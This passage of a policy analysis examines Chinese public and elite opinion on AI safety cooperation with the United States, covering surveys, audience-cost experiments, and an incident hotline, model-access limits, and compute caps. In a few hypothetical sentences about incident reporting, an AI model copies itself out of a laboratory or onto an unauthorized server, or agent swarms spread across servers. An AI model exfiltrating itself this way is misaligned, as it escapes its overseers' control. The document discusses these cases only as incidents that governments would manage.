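The last row is the strongest result, but its wording helped. "Cooperate when appropriate" is hard to object to, and someone could choose it while thinking that cooperation is hardly ever appropriate. Zeller and colleagues take the China Pulse rows as public support for Beijing to engage Washington directly, which goes a little beyond the question, since people can see a common interest between the two countries without wanting them to work together.

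Corvino and Li are the only pollsters who asked a question close to this subject. They asked the Tsinghua and Peking University students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". They found that 60.7% disagreed, 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. The result is ambiguous, although people often quote it as support for cooperation. A student who disagreed might think that the two governments must work together and should start now, that AI will not be developed safely whatever they do, or that cooperation is necessary but will never happen.

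It is also unclear what the students meant by "safely". 64% of them did not agree that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so at least 24% must have held that view and still doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation. This group was presumably concerned about privacy, false information or military accidents. The 60.7% is therefore not a mandate for a treaty against human extinction.

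### Working with a country one does not trust

The polls suggest why distrust of the United States doesn't stop people from supporting cooperation. Of the China Pulse respondents who saw the United States as a threat, 83% named Taiwan and 80% American economic influence, while only 31% named its political values. Their concerns are mostly about particular disputes, which governments can negotiate over. They also saw the most common ground in trade, security and technology, where the disputes are worst, and much less in education, at 29%. Zeller and colleagues expected the reverse, since diplomats usually treat student exchanges as the easy part of the relationship.

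Trade is another reason to support cooperation. Kafura and colleagues found that 71% of respondents thought trade with the United States strengthened China's national security. People who see the relationship as mainly commercial can favor cooperation without liking the United States.

Many experts think the important change is in the balance of power. *Chinese Experts Read the Trump-Xi Summit as a Power-Shift Moment* (2026), in the magazine The Diplomat, covers 50 Chinese-language commentaries on Trump's visit to Beijing. It finds that the optimists thought China had become strong enough that Washington had to deal with it as something closer to an equal, not that Trump was benign or that Washington's intentions had softened. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University added a more calculating reason, writing that three years of stability would "win time and space for our development".

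Wu's reason matters for whether an agreement on AI would last. People who support cooperation because AI is dangerous would want it to continue as AI gets more capable, but people who support it because China needs time have less reason to continue once China has caught up. A poll that asks only whether people support cooperation would count both groups together.

The telephone poll offers a hint that perceived relative strength affects what people want. Among respondents who thought the American economy stronger, 32% wanted a policy of friendly cooperation, against 23% overall. Among those who thought China's economy stronger, 25% wanted to limit American power actively, against 15% overall. Those who thought the two economies about equal were the most likely to want the mixed approach, at 71%. This is only a correlation, and the poll covered economies, not AI models. If something similar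 holds for AI, though, support for friendly cooperation could shrink as Chinese laboratories catch up.

### Terms for cooperation

Pollsters have hardly asked the Chinese public about terms for AI cooperation with the United States, so most of what is known comes from commentators. The best polling evidence is about trade. In the CISS survey, 85.1% supported Chinese countermeasures against American tariffs. Depending on which news reports they had read first, 79–85% gave national dignity as a reason, ahead of protecting industry and gaining leverage in negotiations. Respondents objected to coercion at least as much as to losing money.

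Chinese commentators want equal standing above all. After the September summit, both governments described their relationship with the words "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which the Americans had added. In Trump's trade policy, fairness and reciprocity usually mean opening Chinese markets and shrinking the trade deficit. According to *Diplomacia entusiasta* (Ríos, 2026), Yuyuan Tantian acknowledged the American meaning but interpreted the words as sovereign equality and equal status in international affairs. The wording can therefore satisfy both publics as long as no one presses for a single meaning.

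The Americans have been less tactful about AI. In May Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats this as a contest over who writes the rules. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, was blunter in July, saying he expected Washington to use the talks to lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, and that China wanted only a fairer voice.

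Commentators also reject limits that bind only China. A Fudan University article gives the example of Nvidia's H200 chip. In May, Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy it, under rules that send part of the revenue to the US government and route the chips through the United States for testing. The article explains that, for Beijing, accepting these terms could amount to recognising American authority over supply chains. It calls chips the most "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks.

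The demand to end technology restrictions is softer in some versions than it sounds, so chips may not block an agreement on safety. Wan Zhe wants the technology blockade to end, but says so in a paragraph on industrial cooperation. Under safety, Wan asks for agreed red lines, regular exchange of information, warnings about risk, joint handling of crises and final decisions by humans, and doesn't mention chips. Wan also recommends starting with what is easy. Xiao asks only that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. On this reading, the controls could stay in place while the two governments set up an emergency line.

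People's Daily has made the general point since the first agreement to hold AI talks. After Xi met Biden near San Francisco in 2023, Zhong Sheng wrote in *对话合作是两国唯一正确选择* (roughly, "Dialogue and cooperation are the only right choice for the two countries") that cooperation should not be a one-way street.

A shared definition of risk is hard to reach because whoever defines the danger largely decides who must change their behaviour. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by People's Daily Online, said that abuse of the concept of security had severely damaged trust in technological cooperation. Xiao proposes using the list of risks in the International AI Safety Report, which neither government wrote. Yoshua Bengio led the report with more than 100 experts, and it sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects. Xiao thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest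 opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments agree on that danger. The statement from the Shanghai conference warned of it, much as Bessent had in May.

Malfunctions are more awkward. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at CISS, told China Daily that the two sides should clarify which incidents require notification. If the prescription software at Ms Lin's hospital failed, nobody would expect Beijing to notify Washington. If a swarm of agents spread from an American laboratory to Chinese servers, Beijing would expect to be notified within the hour. But if engineers stopped a model from copying itself out of a laboratory in Hangzhou, China would have to decide whether to tell its main rival about an embarrassing near miss. The United States would face the same choice if this happened in an American laboratory.

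In her September article, Xiao notes that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left Washington to shape much of it. She spread the blame more evenly than she had in May, when she wrote that cooperation required "a shift in mindset" from Washington.

Finally, Chinese officials and scholars want the United Nations to have a role. Wan asks the two countries to coordinate their positions through the UN and the G20 and to listen to developing countries. Zhong Sheng points out that each country has already co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. A role for the UN need not conflict much with a bilateral deal. Two countries are enough to set up an emergency line, but a limit on dangerous models would need many more, since anyone can run an open-weight model anywhere. Still, the UN is partly a way to outvote the United States,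 and China launched WAICO as a separate body. The public may not share the enthusiasm for the UN, since participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national rules.

### How people received the 2026 summits

The foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue in May in a few sentences, and its spokesman said the two leading AI powers "need to work together", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts responded to the visit as a whole with more excitement than usual. Of the 50 authors The Diplomat surveyed, 17 expected a lasting thaw, 16 preferred to wait and see, 11 focused on the three years left of Trump's presidency, and six mainly stressed how fragile the pause was. Wu Xinbo, who had called the previous truce a "fragile stability", wrote that "this time is different" after attending Xi's banquet for Trump.

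That count doesn't show what the 50 thought of the AI dialogue. Fudan University's analysis does discuss it, calling the resumption a positive development and the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while noting that neither government had disclosed an agenda and that their philosophies of governance still differed.

Suspicion of American motives grew over the summer as the talks approached. On 26 July a Global Times commentary said that American "panic" over Chinese open models made sense, and that Washington was now trying to prolong its advantage. Asia Times reported that other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing the race. Chen Xia thought the overture was a manoeuvre before the American midterm elections, and predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". The prediction was mostly right, since the September agreement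 limits neither country's models.

Trade set the mood in September more than AI did. Chinese negotiators had hoped to extend the trade truce by one or two years but got two months, according to Ríos. Ren Yi, a well-connected political blogger, concluded that Trump meant to keep China in suspense and that nobody should fantasize about gifts from him. But Ren also defended the summit's politeness with a Chinese saying about not pointing at the pot that isn't boiling, which means that two people who know a subject will damage their relationship should talk about something else first. An emergency line for AI accidents fits this advice quite well, since it lets the two governments cooperate on AI without settling the argument over chips.

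There is very little evidence of what netizens thought of the AI dialogue. *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability* (Ma, 2026) mentions that Chinese AI memes of the May summit spread widely, and Ríos says that social media reports in September concentrated on the imagery, so people were paying attention. But nobody appears to have collected what they wrote about the dialogue, and the comments that Zhang reports from the Amodei affair don't include a view on talks between the governments. People may have had no opinion of the dialogue, or may have expressed opinions that no researcher gathered.

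### Backing or acquiescence

Chinese officials speak as though the public actively supports cooperation with Washington and would want it even without official encouragement. This differs from acquiescence, in which people leave the policy to the government and wouldn't mind if it changed.

The polling offers some evidence that public support for cooperation is real, because respondents did not simply repeat the official line. Beijing promotes student exchange with the United States, but only 29% of respondents in China Pulse saw a common interest in education, and 40% wanted to restrict Americans in China in response to American visa policy. CISS's respondents saw less room for cooperation on climate change and public health than on security, although officials and scholars often present those subjects as easier. People who disagreed with official preferences on these subjects had some freedom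 to disagree on security and technology too, but most of them did not.

The wording of the student question slightly strengthens the case, because a habit of agreeing with any statement would have produced more students who thought AI would be safe *without* cooperation. Even so, the result fails the 25-point stress test for answers that please the government. The same test cuts the shares who saw common interests in global security and in technology to 46% and 43%. Only the share who accepted at least occasional friendly cooperation, 84% before the test, remains a majority, and that question was not about AI.

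Public opinion also shifts with government policy. On 12 May 2025, during the telephone survey, the two countries announced a trade truce. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% before the truce to 20% after it, and the share who wanted a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. People may have warmed to a country that had just lowered its tariffs, or they may have adopted the tone of television news. The poll results fit both explanations. Either way, support for cooperation that rises by ten points in a few weeks could presumably fall as fast.

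Surveys have hardly tested whether the Chinese public would accept the sacrifices that being a "responsible power" might require. CISS's respondents strongly favoured a larger role for China in the world, and 76% accepted overseas military bases even if they meant greater losses of people and property. They were lukewarm on foreign aid, with about 35% wanting more, 38% wanting the same amount and 27% wanting less. Smeltz and colleagues, using the telephone poll, found the public divided over whether China should seek shared leadership in the world. People seem keener on China being a major power than on some of the responsibilities. Nobody has asked them whether they would accept foreign inspectors in a Chinese AI laboratory, or a slower Chinese model in exchange for a slower American one.

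The Chinese public probably supports talking to Washington, including about technology, and probably would not object to an emergency line. The claim that it supports AI safety cooperation in particular depends on a survey of about a thousand students at two universities in April 2024, before Amodei's essays on China and the Hugging Face incident. No pollster seems to have asked whether people think China, as a responsible power, has a duty to cooperate on AI or merely an interest in doing so.

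An experiment could show fairly cheaply whether people support cooperation or just go along with their government. Pollsters would describe one proposal, such as joint testing of models for biological dangers, and tell randomly chosen groups that it came from Beijing, Washington or the United Nations, with one more group told no source. If support were high only when Beijing had proposed it, people would be following their government, but if support held up when Washington had proposed it, they would want the proposal itself. CISS's news-report test and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggest that the method would work in China.

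## How far public opinion could bind Chinese negotiators

Public opinion plausibly limits what Chinese negotiators can agree to on trade and Taiwan, but the case is much weaker for AI safety and depends heavily on the deal being negotiated. Chinese leaders don't face voters, yet people who study their foreign policy often treat public opinion as a constraint on them. For example, when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), an American non-profit, published an interview with the China Pulse researchers, it presented citizens' views as a guide to the "domestic constraints" on Beijing.

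### What it means for opinion to bind

Public opinion binds Chinese negotiators when the leadership wants an agreement but doesn't sign because it expects anger at home to outweigh the benefits. If it expects less anger, it will still sign, perhaps with softer wording. If the leadership already thought the agreement was against its interests before considering the public's reaction, opinion did not cause the refusal, even if the refusal is popular.

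Public anger that Chinese officials stirred up themselves can look to foreigners like a constraint on Beijing. If hostile headlines created the anger and friendly ones would remove it, leaders can avoid a backlash whenever they like. But they can also lose control of the anger. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that foreigners can learn something from whether Beijing allows nationalist protests, because a protest is risky and difficult to suppress once it has begun.

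Negotiators can also use public opinion as an excuse. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreigners at one table and with their own constituents at another. Any agreement needs approval at home, either formally, as in a parliamentary vote, or informally. Putnam called the set of agreements that would get this approval the "win-set". A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it also lets a negotiator get better terms by saying that he would accept an offer but his public would not. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate public anger at home.

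Citing public opinion as a constraint seems to work best on the people China would most like to convince. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of foreign policy experts, Americans were the most confident that China would back down in a hypothetical crisis that governments were handling behind closed doors. When the scenario included Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those from six Indo-Pacific countries to conclude that China was more determined than they had thought. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Vietnamese observers tended to see Chinese nationalism online as a bluff and took only street protests seriously.

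Chinese officials don't appear to have used public opinion as an excuse in the AI talks. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he claimed public support instead. He said people in both countries had welcomed the new vision of a stable relationship, Xinhua reported.

### Leaders who back down

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for being seen to back down or break a public commitment. The theory grew out of research on democracies, where voters can remove a leader who bluffs. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can face audience costs too, if people at home can punish them and dislike backing down, and if foreigners can see that such punishment is possible.

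Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, tested whether Chinese people disapprove when their government threatens another country and then backs down. In 2014 they gave 3,261 people online a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In some versions, China stayed out. In others, the Chinese government threatened the invader, or went further, and then backed down. The table shows how much more people disapproved of backing down than of staying out, alongside the results of the American experiment that Li and Chen replicated.

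| What the government did before giving up | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force, without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force, with casualties | 13 points | 32 points |

Chinese respondents disapproved of every kind of retreat, but less strongly than Americans did. They minded a retreat less after a show of force than after words alone, so some of them probably gave the government credit for showing force. Li and Chen concluded that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than elected leaders.

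Their second experiment, in 2015, is closer to AI diplomacy because it was about a promise to cooperate. They told 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. When China promised troops and sent them, disapproval was the same as when it had stayed out. When China promised troops and never sent them, disapproval was 7.3 points higher, and when it sent them and withdrew halfway, 10 points higher. Most people who disapproved of the broken promise were worried about China's reputation, and some wrote that a responsible great power should do its share. If people react similarly to AI agreements, Beijing would lose little public support by promising to warn Washington about accidents but would lose some by breaking that promise, so public opinion could help hold China to a deal.

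Leaders can also avoid much of the disapproval by the way they present a concession. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in China about an imaginary conflict with Japan in which the Chinese leader makes concessions. Approval of the leader rose when he promised economic sanctions in place of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointed to the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted UN mediation. It fell below the starting level only when he backed down because of American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

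Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found compatible results in two more experiments, on China's territorial and maritime disputes. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, they report that people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague and ultimately empty threats. Approval also rose when officials justified restraint by promising future success, or recalled past injustices by foreign powers against China.

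Some newer work is less encouraging. In parallel experiments in China and the United States, Kai Quek and colleagues found signs of the security dilemma in both publics, meaning that each side's precautions frighten the other. According to the University of Hong Kong, where Quek teaches, asking people to take the other side's point of view can backfire when they feel their identity or goals are threatened. A Chinese official who tried to win support for a deal by explaining why Americans worry about Chinese AI might therefore do more harm than good.

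These experiments were mostly about war and territory, subjects on which Chinese schools and television have given people firm views. They also measured approval of imaginary decisions rather than consequences for real leaders. They are better evidence of which arguments work than of how much an unpopular AI deal would hurt China's leaders.

### Four premises

Public opinion can stop an AI safety deal that China's leaders want only if four things are true:

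1. People care strongly about it.
2. They learn what the deal says.
3. Officials pay a price for ignoring them.
4. Officials can't cheaply change their minds.

The evidence that the Chinese public cares strongly about AI risk is weak. Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth of seventeen in the CISS threat ranking, and there are no known Chinese protests about AI catastrophe. In the telephone poll by Kafura and colleagues, 56% named trade and economic ties as the most important basis of the relationship with the United States, while 27% named common security interests, which would include an AI safety deal.

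Jobs are an exception. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of AI replacing workers has risen sharply in the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party has begun to worry about the public's anxiety. But this fear wouldn't necessarily make an agreement with Washington harder to reach, since workers who expect AI to take their jobs have no obvious reason to object if the two governments agree to build such systems more slowly.

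The Chinese public also has little chance to learn the terms. Xinhua's account of the September AI talks between Chinese and American officials, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", wording common in Chinese readouts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the standing dialogue and the incident channel in a few sentences and didn't explain how either would work. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the whole summit "light on details".

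American officials are the most likely source of leaks. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of comparing test methods, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he made the agreement on military decisions public, as AsiaOne reported. Beijing can keep terms off the evening news in China, but it can't keep them out of the American press, which Chinese technology writers read closely. Those writers would then learn the terms as described by an American official who wants to look tough.

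Officials sometimes face consequences for ignoring the public. Public anger over the treatment of delivery riders changed China's rules on algorithms within about a year, and officials fear street protests above all. But Li and Chen's respondents had mild punishments in mind. Of those who disapproved of the government's handling of the invasion, 52% said they would forward posts about it, 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. Platforms can delete such posts. When the government backed down, disapproval rose by 6 points among Party members, who are closest to the decision-makers, and by 11 points among non-members.

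Chinese officials are probably more likely to lose their jobs for covering up an AI accident at home than for making an AI safety deal with the United States. In 2003, the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing after they concealed the spread of SARS.

Officials can often change people's minds, too, sometimes by sounding angry. *The Dog That Barks*, a 2018 lecture by the political scientist Frances Yaping Wang listed by the University of Notre Dame, uses 19 diplomatic crises over territory to explain how China manages opinion. When an international tribunal heard the Philippines' case over the South China Sea in 2016, Beijing ran a media campaign that calmed militant opinion and prepared people for a moderate policy. In *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (2023), Wang and Andrew Chubb list mobilising, threatening, diverting and pacifying as possible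 reasons why governments play up embarrassing foreign incidents at home.

September 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering on the 14th, Global Times called collaboration with the United States an imperative on the 18th, and by the 28th China was describing the AI dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Attacking an American executive may have made it easier for officials to talk to his government, since they had just shown they weren't soft.

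Those four days don't prove that Beijing can reverse public opinion in a week. The column published on the 18th was in English, and state media didn't have to change anyone's mind, because their attacks on Amodei had left the two presidents free to agree.

### Changing ratings with a few news reports

The trade-news experiment in CISS's 2025 poll directly tested how easily opinion of the United States changes. These were the average ratings out of 100, with the group that read no news as the control.

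| News that respondents read first | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 40.7 |
| Positive | 48.1 |
| Neutral | 49.8 |
| Negative | 35.3 |

Neutral news improved America's rating as much as positive news did. Chinese readers may discount praise, or they may expect news about trade with the United States to be bad and respond well to any report that isn't. Either way, a government that wanted people to accept a deal would mostly need to stop publishing hostile stories, rather than publish many friendly ones.

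Ratings moved much more than judgements, though. In each group, between 47% and 52% said both countries were losing the trade war. The negative-news group scored the American impact on China's economy at 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the overall average of 3.42. CISS gives a comparison for only one policy question, which was about retaliating against American tariffs. In the control group, 55.6% completely supported retaliation, compared with 48.8% of those who had read a few paragraphs of positive news.

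There is reason to be cautious about these results, because the groups may have differed in more than what they read. In the control group, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, against 33% of all respondents. If the four groups were the same size, the other three averaged about 25%, even though one of them had just read bad news about America, which shouldn't make people keener to move there. CISS's report doesn't explain how it assigned people to groups.

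The experiment also involved a single exposure, and participants answered immediately afterwards, so it did not measure whether the effect lasted. None of the questions was about AI policy, so the results can't show how many people would change their minds about an AI agreement. They do make it hard to believe that the public's general dislike of the United States is a fixed obstacle. But that dislike can return just as quickly, and the US government's own actions cause some of the bad news that could revive it.

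### Readiness to sacrifice over trade and chips

The best evidence that public opinion could bind Chinese negotiators comes from trade. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports on the same China Pulse survey in which 73% of respondents saw the United States as a threat. If Washington started a new trade war, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even if that harmed China's economy. Support for retaliation was higher among respondents over 40 than younger ones (63% against 57%), and among men than women (65% against 58%).

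Most people (57%) expected the dispute to end in a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides. Another 29% expected the United States to make great concessions, and only 5% expected China to, so a deal that favored the United States would surprise most of the public. According to The Star, Zeller told reporters that the Chinese public thinks it lives in a "G2 world", one with two leading powers, and expects the United States "to meet them there".

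People were even less interested in negotiating with Washington over chips. When pollsters offered four responses to continued American limits on chip exports, 40% preferred restricting China's exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and China largely controls. Another 35% preferred investing more in Chinese chips, 21% buying chips through third countries, and 4% negotiating. Respondents could pick only one, so many who didn't choose talks as the best response may not have minded them, but 4% is still strikingly low. People had noticed that rare earth restrictions worked in 2025.

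This anger extends beyond poll respondents to engineers, who have their own reasons to resent the controls. Many of them read Liu Shengyu's post on Amodei and sympathized with it.

There are three reasons to doubt that public support for retaliation would stop an AI agreement. First, respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. Second, retaliation is also the patriotic answer, so the 62% support may be overstated, and the 25-point stress test lowers it to 37%. Third, support seems to shrink when people think about the harm to China. In the CISS survey, whose question did not mention that harm, 85% backed countermeasures, though part of the gap between the two polls may come from their samples.

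The last reason is what has happened in practice. The tariff truce of May 2025 was a compromise reached under heavy American pressure, and public opinion of the United States improved. On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened the chip controls again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new curbs would test the limits of the détente. Three days after the curbs, Xi greeted Trump warmly in Shenzhen, where the two held hands and briefly hugged, Ng reported, and asked him for closer coordination on AI risks. Anger about chips does not seem to be enough to keep Chinese leaders away from AI talks.

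### Three possible deals

The premises give different answers for different agreements.

| Deal | Would people care strongly? | Would they learn the terms? | Could officials suffer for it? | Could officials cheaply win people over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotline for AI incidents | No | Only that it exists | Only after a cover-up | Yes |
| Joint limits on models reaching terrorists and criminals | Few, mostly developers | Developers would | A little | Mostly |
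| Inspected limits on computing power, with US chip controls unchanged | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

The two governments agreed in September to set up an AI incident hotline, and public opinion did not stop them. Logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposes that such a channel might handle an autonomous system that malfunctions, a compromised one that attacks power grids or hospitals in several countries, or an advanced model that is stolen and spread around the world. It argues that existing lines between the two capitals and the two militaries lack the speed, technical expertise, protocols and resilience for this. An earlier proposal in Lawfare gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

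None of these calls requires China to give anything up, and officials could easily present a hotline as what responsible powers do. Ms Lin, the pharmacist in Chengdu, already wants one. Trouble would come if people later learned that Beijing had told Washington about an accident in a Chinese laboratory before telling them. An official who feared that would be tempted not to call. So public opinion is unlikely to prevent a hotline, but it could make one less useful.

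**Joint limits on models reaching non-state groups.** Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. An agreement might require companies to protect their models from theft, check who their customers are, and test whether new models could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Few people would protest against that. A leader could also use the arguments that worked on Quek and Johnston's respondents, by appealing to China's peaceful identity and putting a UN body in charge of the list of dangers.

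The difficult clause would be the one on open-weight models. If a model fails the test, the obvious remedy is to keep its weights private, as the leading American companies already do with theirs. Many Chinese developers would see this as Beijing endorsing Anthropic's business model. They would care enough to learn the terms, and they have large followings, but they are a small group. A ban that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would still let them release nearly everything they release now, and officials could probably tolerate their complaints. The complaints would matter more if the ban covered the abilities in which Chinese models were strongest.

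**Inspected limits on computing power.** Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a company's chips can do, and training the most capable models generally takes the most of it. A limit would cap how much compute any company could use for one model. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and check records of how they had been used.

Suppose the cap is 100 units, the largest American company uses 150 and the largest Chinese one uses 40. On paper, this is a good deal for China, since the American company has to cut back by a third while the Chinese one is allowed to grow to two and a half times its size. But the Chinese company needs chips to grow. If the export controls stay, it remains near 40 and still has to accept foreign inspectors on site.

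Public opinion looks more likely to bind Chinese negotiators on a deal involving chip controls and inspections. People care about chips and national dignity, inspectors are hard to hide, and American politicians would insist on publishing the terms. Officials would find it difficult to calm people down because they have spent years telling them that the controls are containment. China has also publicly claimed an equal right to develop AI since 2023, so accepting such a deal would mean backing down from a commitment the public cares about.

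But Chinese leaders would probably reject the deal even without public pressure, because they object to the controls as much as the public does. On the invented scale, the deal is worth minus 5 to them before counting any public anger. American negotiators who are told that the Chinese people would never accept it should suspect they are hearing Putnam's excuse, even if the claim is true.

Public opinion could start to bind negotiators if China's leaders changed their minds and wanted a deal, for instance after a serious accident in China. To soften public opposition, they could insist on Chinese inspectors in American data centres, hand the inspections to a UN agency, or explain that a pause now protects China's development later. Some easing of American chip controls would help more than any of these, but Chinese and American experts disagree about such a trade. Sheehan argues that Washington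 must not trade chips for safety, because a government that accepts safety measures as a grudging concession won't carry them out properly. That is a reasonable concern, but without such a trade the Chinese public would see China making a concession and getting nothing in return.

Threats would be the worst way for Washington to get an AI deal. Salib, whose proposal has Washington ready to threaten to throttle chips, may be right that Beijing needs a reason to sign. But Quek and Johnston's respondents turned against a leader who made concessions only when he had given in to American threats. Those threats were military, and a threat over chips might provoke less anger, but it would still give nationalists their strongest argument against a deal. A private threat would do less damage than a public one.

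Washington may constrain negotiations more than Chinese public opinion does. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that might restrict AI, EconoTimes reported. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Even strong Chinese public support for limits subject to inspection would not change that.

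### The people who would have to carry it out

A few thousand researchers, engineers and policy advisers fit the four premises much better than the public does. They care about AI, and some have staked their careers on it. They read the terms of an agreement, in English if necessary. An editorial in People's Daily will change few of their minds. They can also punish officials without protesting, by doing their jobs badly.

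Beijing can use the hotline to report an escaped AI system only if someone in the laboratory tells the government. An engineer who finds that a model has copied itself to an unauthorized server, and shuts it down, will report the incident if she trusts the channel. If she thinks the report will reach Washington and lead to new sanctions on her employer, she may decide the incident was too minor to report. Limits on computing power would also depend on laboratory staff, because the people who run the training would know how to hide it.

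The government also has a lot of power over AI companies. It licenses their products, funds many of their laboratories and can order them to comply, so an open refusal is hard to imagine. The companies' consent still matters because officials rely on them for judgments they can't easily check themselves, such as which abilities are dangerous and whether a test is meaningful. For this reason, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment recommends bringing the companies' technical knowledge into the talks, while remembering that they have interests of their own.

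Putnam's main example suggests why this small group could be decisive. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Foreign pressure worked because each country had a faction that already wanted the policy but was too weak to win alone. China has such a faction for AI safety in Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. It may find allies among people who want limits for other reasons. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) describes a growing number of sceptics in China's media, universities and policy circles who think the technology is overhyped, worry about jobs, and complain of wasted money. They might well support slower and more careful development without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

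Nobody has polled the others, so it is unclear how many would go along. Sheehan and Zhuang found them sceptical of a slowdown but not firmly opposed, so a good deal depends on persuasion. Distrust of Anthropic and pride in open models make them harder to persuade. Their views also depend partly on what the two governments do. The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that key groups may not engage with the idea of pacing AI until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least a possibility. Beijing has begun to allow some discussion of the practical side. Two weeks after the summit, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings of what the dialogue could usefully do. The article was in English, so engineers in China would have to seek it out.
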